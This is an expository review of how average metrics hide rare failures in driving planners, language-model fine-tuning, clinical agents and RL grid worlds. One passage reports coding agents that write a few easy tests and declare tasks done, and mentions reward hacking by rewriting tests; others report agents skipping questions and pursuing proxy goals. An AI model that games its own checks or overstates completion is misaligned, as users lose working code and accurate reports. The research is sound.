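PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's forecasts can improve without changing how the car drives. Dauner and colleagues added a network that corrected the later part of PDM-Closed's plans. This doubled the open-loop score but left the driving unchanged, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan.

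nuPlan's developers warn, in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar rule controls the surrounding cars. This probably isn't the main reason for its lead, since it scored almost the same when the other cars replayed recordings. A more serious limit on what the results say about early stopping is that the planners have very different designs. Checkpoints from one training run have much more in common, so their open-loop scores could be a better guide. Dauner and colleagues also did not test new towns or new types of scenario.

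### Driving benchmarks in 2026

Bench2Drive is now the usual closed-loop test for policies that drive directly from sensor data, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). It has 220 short routes in CARLA, each designed around one difficult situation. The routes cover 44 scenarios (*MomADv2*, 2026), which gives unusual situations far more weight than they would have in ordinary traffic. The overall success rate is still an average, so if each scenario has five routes, a policy that always fails one scenario loses only 2.3 percentage points. *Comfortably Stuck* also found that implementation details dominate the benchmark's comfort score, so closed-loop scores can be misleading too.

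NAVSIM, another common benchmark, falls between open and closed loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in the first version, the policy plans once from a real recording and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds, while the other traffic does not react to the car. The second version adds follow-up images that depend on the first plan, and has a separate set of hard, uncommon scenes.

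*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for eight driving methods. The average distance between predicted and recorded paths had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be ideal, and the correlation was not statistically significant. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers safety and progress, had a correlation of 0.90, though it still put some methods in the wrong order. Its collision component, the part most directly about safety, had a correlation of only 0.45 because nearly every method scored close to the maximum, so it was little help in telling which method was better. Eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends that researchers report a test on real recordings together with a closed-loop one.

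Researchers have tried to make nuPlan harder as well. Most of the 1,118 scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used involve basic driving, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). A newer set, Test14-Hard, contains the 20 scenarios of each type on which PDM-Closed did worst, so it may leave out situations that PDM-Closed handles well but a learned policy does not. interPlan adds 80 hand-designed scenarios. Even so, *Fail2Drive* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks lack a wide variety of unfamiliar situations for closed-loop testing.

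### Failure rates by difficulty

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, directly measured what an overall failure rate can hide. They divided more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. They trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would collide, or nearly collide, if it drove through a segment in simulation, and used its scores to pick out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a large set of segments. They used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, reasoning that hard situations are generally less frequent.

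They compared four ways of training a policy:

- Behaviour cloning uses the recordings alone.
- MGAIL also imitates, but it practises in simulation, so it learns from states that its own actions produce.
- SAC uses reinforcement learning alone, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.
- BC-SAC combines that penalty with behaviour cloning.

The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. The unsorted set is a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary segments. Route progress is the distance the car travelled on that set as a percentage of the distance the human travelled.

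| Policy | Training segments | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unsorted set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| SAC | All | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 77.8 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
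| MGAIL | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC | Hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The two MGAIL policies failed at almost the same rate on the unsorted set, 2.48% and 2.45%. On the hardest 1% of segments, the policy trained on all segments failed 7.28% of the time, compared with 4.21% for the policy trained on hard segments. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have had little reason to prefer the policy trained on hard segments.

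The overall rate can also be lower for a policy that fails more often on hard segments. Among policies trained on all segments, MGAIL had the lowest failure rate on the unsorted set but failed almost twice as often as BC-SAC on the hardest 1%. After training on hard segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest 1%. MGAIL's failure rate on the unsorted set was still slightly lower, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs.

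If segments this hard make up 1% of ordinary driving, lowering their failure rate from 7.28% to 4.21% would prevent only about three failures in 10,000 segments. At a true failure rate of 2.5%, the number of failures in 10,000 segments typically varies by about 16 by chance alone.

After training on hard segments, BC-SAC covered 87.6% of the human's distance, compared with 96.6% for MGAIL, so some of its safety advantage may come from driving less far in ten seconds. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because SAC was slower still and failed more often. Some failures may also have been counted unfairly, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for a policy that drove differently from the human. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL.

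These results are all closed-loop, so the only problem here is the averaging gap. Lu and colleagues compared finished policies and did not test either measure as a stopping rule.

### When loss and driving improve together

The strongest evidence in favour of open-loop loss also comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move. They used about 450,000 hours of driving. Prediction loss fell steadily as the researchers increased training compute, provided they enlarged the network and the dataset together.

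Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted a series of these networks to drive, and tested each in 30-second simulations. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell steadily as compute increased. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies did not find this because they compared models with different architectures and training objectives, whereas this study changed only the scale.

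That explanation is plausible for nuPlan, where the planners had little in common. The result is also good evidence that driving tends to improve when a larger training effort lowers the loss. But choosing a checkpoint is a different problem, because all the candidates come from one network and one dataset. In Cowling's robot experiments, error and success improved together as the number of demonstrations grew, but no relation was detectable among checkpoints trained on equal amounts of data. Baniodeh and colleagues did not compare loss with driving performance across checkpoints within a training run.

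Two features of the test may have strengthened the link between loss and driving. First, two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human's progress, so the test partly measures imitation, as the loss does. Second, the researchers used simulated driving results to adjust how assertively each policy drove before counting its failures, which a team with only the loss could not do.

The researchers chose test scenarios for interest and variety, so the results reflect more than routine driving. But they report only the total number of failures, which does not show whether failures in rare scenarios fell. If the total fell from 1,000 to 500 while all 20 failures in one unusual situation remained, the curve would look almost the same as if those 20 had also halved. The researchers note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the training data, and suggest that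 models may need more data to learn less common behaviour.

### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a recall Waymo issued in December 2025 over a software defect that could make its cars pass such a bus after slowing or stopping. This error would be hard to find by comparing the car's actions with a careful driver's frame by frame, because the car might brake and wait correctly for several seconds and go wrong only when it set off again.

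The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had begun investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating every affected car by 17 November 2025.

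On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. It had identified a large number of incidents, most of them after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, and that the total number of incidents is not public. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the failure rate rose or fell without that total and the number of buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, though schools were on holiday for part of that time.

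A fleet could have an excellent crash rate while repeatedly passing stopped school buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the violations it covered did not increase the number of crashes per mile. Counting school bus violations separately would expose the problem.

The case does not show that early stopping caused the failure. NHTSA is still investigating why the later incidents happened. The cause could be the training data, hand-written rules or the way several parts of the software work together.

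## Language models: fine-tuning loss, reward scores and consistency

Developers usually train a language-model agent first with supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning with text as the action, and then with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this order typically gives the best reported results when developers can train a reliable reward model. Developers have to choose which fine-tuned checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from, and validation loss is the obvious criterion.

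*RLSR* (2025) explains that the model predicts each token from the example answer up to that point, never from its own earlier words. Like a robot's validation loss, the fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't measure what happens after the model makes a mistake.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises moving on to reinforcement learning once the fine-tuning loss flattens. It treats fine-tuning mainly as a way to teach the form of an answer and to check that the training software works. It also warns that a smooth loss curve shows only that the model can imitate the examples.

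### InstructGPT and the rising validation loss

The best-known case of a team overruling validation loss is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.
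2. People ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, to limit over-optimisation of the learned reward.

Fine-tuning ran for 16 epochs. Validation loss showed overfitting after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward-model score and people's ratings, so the researchers chose the checkpoint by its reward-model score on validation data. That score was an imperfect substitute for human judgement. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of people outside their training data 69.6% of the time, though human raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

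Answers can improve even as the loss rises, partly because the loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of the example answers. Suppose half the example answers open with "Yes" and half with "Certainly", and both are equally good. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word. After more training, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and "Certainly" 0.05. Its average loss on that word would rise to 1.52, but its answers would be no worse for the reader.

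*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found the same pattern in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest task success always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. In the run with the largest gap, success rose from 45.4% after the first epoch to 52.1% after the sixth. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so which of the later checkpoints scored highest was partly luck. The last checkpoint of that run scored 51.8%, so keeping it would have captured nearly all of the gain.

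Choosing a checkpoint by loss can do much less harm. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. The lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. On the mathematics runs, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points but had no detectable advantage over keeping the last checkpoint (0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to +0.35).

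Chang and colleagues also measured how much of a "best" checkpoint's lead is due to chance. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, then scored it on the other half. It led the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the first half and 0.05 points on the second. A team that reports accuracy on the same questions it used to pick a checkpoint will therefore overstate the gain from selection.

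### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

The checkpoint that gives the best answers may not be the best one to train further. The choice of checkpoint matters because reinforcement learning may add much less than fine-tuning did. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a programming olympiad from 21.7% to 24.9% without fine-tuning, and from 46.7% to 48.5% after three epochs of fine-tuning. The third-epoch checkpoint gave the best final result of the starting points tested.

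In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied which measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict performance after it. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems, varying the number of examples, how they selected them and the number of epochs. They then trained each model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The project used more than a million GPU-hours.

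In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. For this reason, Kang and colleagues measured pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, as well as single-attempt accuracy.

Single-attempt accuracy can miss large differences between checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem on half of its attempts. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but A's pass@64 is 50% and B's is almost 100%. GRPO would get no training signal from A, because A's answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong, whereas B would produce a mix of right and wrong answers to almost every problem.

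The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual result after reinforcement learning, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Measure before reinforcement learning | Llama 3 8B, one dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B, one dataset | Llama 3 8B, different datasets | Mistral NeMo 12B, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
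| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

For models trained on examples from one dataset, held-out loss predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning almost as well as pass@64 and much better than accuracy did. As Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples for more epochs, accuracy kept rising, but held-out loss also rose and the later gain from reinforcement learning shrank. Eight epochs gave better accuracy than two before reinforcement learning but visibly worse accuracy after it, so a team that dismissed the rising loss because accuracy was still improving would have chosen the wrong checkpoint.

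This is compatible with the InstructGPT result, because a rising loss can harm later training without making the current answers worse. The model that nearly always opens with "Yes" gives equally good answers, but it has almost stopped producing the alternative. If a model stops producing whole methods of solving a problem in the same way, reinforcement learning has fewer methods to try. *SignalReasoner* (2026) gives this explanation for why reinforcement learning from a small model's final checkpoint led to noticeably worse accuracy than from an earlier one. The model was trained on wireless-engineering problems, and its validation loss had fallen to 0.684 and then risen to about 0.71.

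The checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best starting point. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two epochs on half of the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. They suggest discarding candidates with both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because it partly depends on how closely each dataset resembles the validation examples. The correlations cover only mathematics and two models. The researchers excluded a third, Qwen3 4B, because it finished at nearly the same level whatever its fine-tuning.

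Reinforcement learning can collapse if the model has had too little fine-tuning beforehand, or too much. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to run Python code while reasoning, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training eventually collapsed from epochs 1 and 16 but not from epoch 8. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but with little benefit, and reinforcement learning amplified this behavior. The epoch-16 checkpoint was more accurate on a single attempt than the epoch-8 one, so choosing between them by accuracy would have led to a collapse. Cheng and colleagues recommend watching pass@k and answer length instead. Three starting points are too few to show exactly where the safe range begins and ends.

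Changing the fine-tuning method can also preserve more of the rare material that has little effect on the average loss. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) skipped examples that the model already fitted well, to focus training on the poorly learned tail of the data. This often raised pass@16 on mathematics and coding tests, by up to 17 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, single-attempt accuracy was up to 4 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

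### Average reward and rare medical emergencies

Reinforcement learning replaces the fine-tuning loss with a measure of results, but that measure is still an average. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested how this averaging affects rare cases in three simulated medical tasks. In one task, the agent sees a patient with chest or abdominal pain, asks about findings one at a time, and then chooses an action, such as routine evaluation or emergency treatment. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

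Rewarding only the outcome often raised the average reward while teaching the agent to decide too early. In the chest and abdominal task, dropping one question from every conversation would raise the average reward by 0.03. Because only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, that gain would outweigh a loss of up to 0.9 on each of them.

When fine-tuning had already taught an agent to gather information carefully, reinforcement learning raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but it performed worse on high-risk patients. In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed many of the high-risk cases from the fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning did not reliably repair the resulting weakness, even though the model still sometimes produced the right behaviour. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition improved results in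 the chest and abdominal task across three training runs.

The study has little evidence on high-risk patients. Its main test set included only two, so a change in one patient's outcome greatly changes the high-risk score. The experiment on missing examples had 14 high-risk patients among 200, and most of the other comparisons used a single training run. The patients were also simulated, with fixed yes-or-no findings. The study is more useful for showing how average reward can favour a worse agent than for estimating how often this happens.

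### High scores and repeated success

The best language models now score so highly on simple questions that their averages barely distinguish them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond average scores, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family tests one skill, and its questions differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

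The researchers ran each question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would get four attempts at one question right, and the chance that it would get all 16 attempts right across a family of four questions, with four attempts at each. The table shows these chances as percentages for the five best models and, for comparison, the one ranked twelfth.

| Model | One attempt right | Four of four on one question | All 16 across a family |
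|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, although each got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts had to be right. Some of the wider gap is inevitable, because one error in 16 attempts fails the whole family.

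The size of the drop also indicates what kind of errors a model makes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% success rate per attempt would give it only a 70% chance of 16 successes in a row. The actual figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Other models are more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

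Failures were also usually limited to one question in a family. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. The original question was no more likely to be the troublesome one than its variants. A test suite with one version of each scenario would therefore miss most of these failures, even if it covered every scenario. Similarly, testing a delivery robot at one blocked doorway could miss a failure that occurs only when the boxes blocking it are a different colour.

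Consistency and pass@64 can rank models in opposite orders. In the earlier example, checkpoint B is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, but its chance of solving a given problem 16 times in a row is one in 65,536. Checkpoint A always solves the same half of the problems, so it would be safer to deploy if its users could identify those problems.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the failure rates overstate how often people would meet such errors in everyday use. But six attempts per question are far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in thousands of attempts, and finding such errors requires special estimation methods. The test also covers only single answers, not agents that act over many steps.

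### Coding agents and edge cases

Averages can also mislead teams that build coding agents. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding agent reads. Its developers decided against early stopping on loss because the loss measured agreement with one teacher's output, not usefulness to the agent. They compared the last five checkpoints on held-out text, then tried the promising ones on real work. The final checkpoint matched the teacher's wording best on some average measures, but the developers released an earlier one, the only checkpoint to pass all four real-work tests. In one of those tests, the final checkpoint compressed text more at a setting meant to compress it less.

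Coding agents can also make the mistake themselves when they decide that a task is finished. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes seeing this while training and evaluating large agents. Fu uses "early stopping" to mean that the agent ends its task too soon, not that an engineer ends its training. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. Its code missed edge cases and did not meet the real requirement.

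Fu illustrates the pattern with an example from Google DeepMind's research on an agent that writes its own tests before its code. The agent first writes a test that checks that an empty list as input gives an empty list as output. It then writes a program that returns an empty list for any input. The test is correct and the program passes it, but fails on nearly every other input. The agent's tests work like a validation set of only easy cases, with the added problem that the agent chose them.

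Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Monitoring for tampering wouldn't catch an agent whose tests are genuine but too easy. In Fu's experience, forcing the agent to keep working or fine-tuning it on better examples helps considerably. The problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, and Fu considers its cause unclear. Fu describes how these agents miss edge cases but gives no failure rates.

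## Reinforcement learning experiments: when average reward hides rare levels

Average return can hide rare failures just as average loss can, because failing a rare scenario barely changes the average. Murphy and Saenz could test this on only a handful of high-risk patients. In simulated mazes, researchers can generate thousands of scenarios, called levels, and control how often each type appears. This lets them measure how common a type of level must be before an agent trained on average return learns to handle it.

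### A mouse that learns to go to the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. A mouse that learns to go to the corner can still find its way through a maze, but it ignores cheese anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, and a level where pursuing it earns less reward than going to the cheese is a distinguishing level.

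Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that average return does not always rule out such a mouse. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy in every level. It would earn the maximum wherever the two goals agree and lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average would fall short by at most α, which is no more than ε.

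For example, suppose one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. The mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return within 0.001 of the best possible. If training ends once the average return stops rising by more than 0.001, it could end with this mouse, because learning the intended goal would raise the average by no more than that. The same mouse could lose almost all of its reward if every maze in deployment has its cheese away from the corner.

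The theorem doesn't say that training will produce such a policy. That depends partly on which goal the network learns more easily.

### Why minimising the worst regret avoids the problem

Regret is the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return possible there. For a policy π in a level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. If boxes block the delivery robot's doorway but the other corridor is open, the best possible return is 1. A robot that never turns round gets 0, so its regret is 1. If boxes block both corridors, no policy can deliver the parcel, and the regret is 0.

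Minimax regret training sets the agent against an adversary, an algorithm that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent then trains on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result in this contest has an average regret of at most ε under any mixture of levels:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
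2. A policy within ε of that has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The adversary could have chosen the mixture of levels that occurs in deployment, so the regret there can't exceed the worst case.

This argument does not depend on the share α. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in a maze with its cheese elsewhere, whether such mazes make up a tenth of the training levels or a millionth. But the guarantee requires that the adversary can find or build such a maze, and that the reward is correct there. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the bound loosens in proportion to the gap.

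Training on the levels with the lowest return would be simpler, but it favors impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the mouse. For most training mixtures, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels that the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of zero.

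### How common a level must be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They scored each trained policy only on distinguishing levels. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture and maximises average return.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
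|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. They also scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they could solve mazes but were pursuing the wrong goal.

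The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for the agent to train on. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, so once it finds a rare type of level, it can produce more of them. Both methods usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than chance. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%.

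How well the methods did at lower shares depended on how they estimated regret. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could compute in these small worlds. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every share they tried above zero. In most applications nobody knows the best possible return, so the researchers also tried substituting the highest return the agent had ever achieved in each level.

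This substitute failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Ordinary levels there have 3 keys and 10 chests, while most distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so its best result so far is well below what is possible. This makes its estimated regret too low, and the adversary passes over the levels it should choose.

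The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these experiments. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers represented each once, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares. They also cite earlier work on a modified CoinRun game, where 2% was enough.

### Longer training

Training past the plateau in average return might solve the problem, since more training brings the policy closer to optimal and so lowers ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where standard training was at its most robust, by training for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million.

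Longer training helped slightly. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, so ending training there would have produced a worse policy. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1.5 billion steps, standard training performed worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The choice of levels therefore mattered more than the stopping time, at least in this world.

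### CVaR: testing an agent on its own worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew in advance which levels would expose the failure. In Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, the researchers introduced a test that does not need this knowledge. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of the average outcome in the worst cases. Here, the CVaR at 1% is an agent's average success rate over the 1% of levels where it does worst, and the CVaR at 100% is its ordinary success rate. The test has four steps:

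1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are possible to solve.
2. Run the policy ten times on each level.
3. Select the levels with the lowest success rates, for instance the worst 1%.
4. Run the policy again on the selected levels, and average the success rate over the new runs.

The fourth step removes a selection bias. Suppose an agent has the same 90% chance of solving every level. By chance alone, the worst 100 of the 10,000 levels would have an average success rate of about 58% in the first set of runs. New runs on those levels would give about 90%, the correct figure.

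Rutherford and colleagues used the test to compare training methods in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with a laser scanner drives to a goal without hitting obstacles. The methods included domain randomisation, PLR, ACCEL and their own, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). All had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL did clearly better on the worst levels, over a wide range of cut-offs.

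Results were similar in Minigrid, a standard set of simulated mazes. Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test mazes, but SFL was significantly better on the worst randomly generated ones. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed similarly even on their worst levels. Testing on the worst levels can separate agents only if some of the random levels are hard enough.

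CVaR at 1% can also miss very rare levels. If blocked doorways occur in one level in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 levels contains about ten. Failing all ten would lower the CVaR by at most ten percentage points, because it averages over the worst 100 levels. If they occur in one level in 100,000, the sample has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Finding them requires a more targeted search, for example with a learned predictor of failure.

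### Why regret estimates often select easy levels

Rutherford and colleagues also examined why the regret-based methods did no better. These methods did not calculate true regret. They relied on one of two estimates, both of which use the agent's value function, its own prediction of the return it will get:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, minus the return that the value function predicts.
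- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the value function predicted.

In JaxNav, neither estimate reliably identified the levels the agent could solve only some of the time. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although regret should fall as an agent improves.

For example, suppose the delivery robot always completes one trip, for a return of 1, but its value function predicts only 0.7 because the scanner can't see round the next corner. MaxMC scores this trip 0.3, although the true regret is zero. Suppose the robot has never completed another trip, which goes past a blocked doorway. Its highest return there is 0, so MaxMC scores that trip zero or less, although the true regret is 1. MaxMC would therefore direct training towards the trip the robot has already mastered.

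The table shows how often agents solved the levels that each method had stored for training, averaged over the whole run. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

| Method | Mean success rate on stored levels | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
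| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

SFL runs the current policy on thousands of random levels to measure p, then selects levels by learnability. These extra runs take little time in a fast simulator but could take much longer elsewhere.

Rutherford and colleagues think the regret estimates failed because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its value function poor. This may also explain why regret-based training worked better for Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their agents saw the whole maze, and their estimate subtracted the agent's actual return instead of a predicted one.

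Learnability can also miss rare scenarios. A level that the agent always fails has p = 0, so its learnability is zero, the same as for a level it has mastered. If the delivery robot never turns round at a blocked doorway, SFL's score does not favour selecting that doorway, whereas true regret would give it the highest possible score. In single-agent JaxNav, a version of SFL that used true regret matched the original, but only after the researchers removed the unsolvable levels.

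Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a larger advantage for true regret. They ran the same CVaR test on Minigrid, where the best possible return is known. When their method selected levels by true regret, it did far better on the worst levels than any other method they tried. Earlier guarantees for regret-based training held only if the agent and the adversary reached an equilibrium, which nothing ensured. Monette and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve. The version in their experiments departs from some of the proof's assumptions because doing so improves performance in practice.

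### When regret is high but nothing can reduce it

Even a perfect measure of regret can direct training to the wrong levels. The proof that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralisation assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in. If two levels look identical but require different actions, no policy can do well in both.

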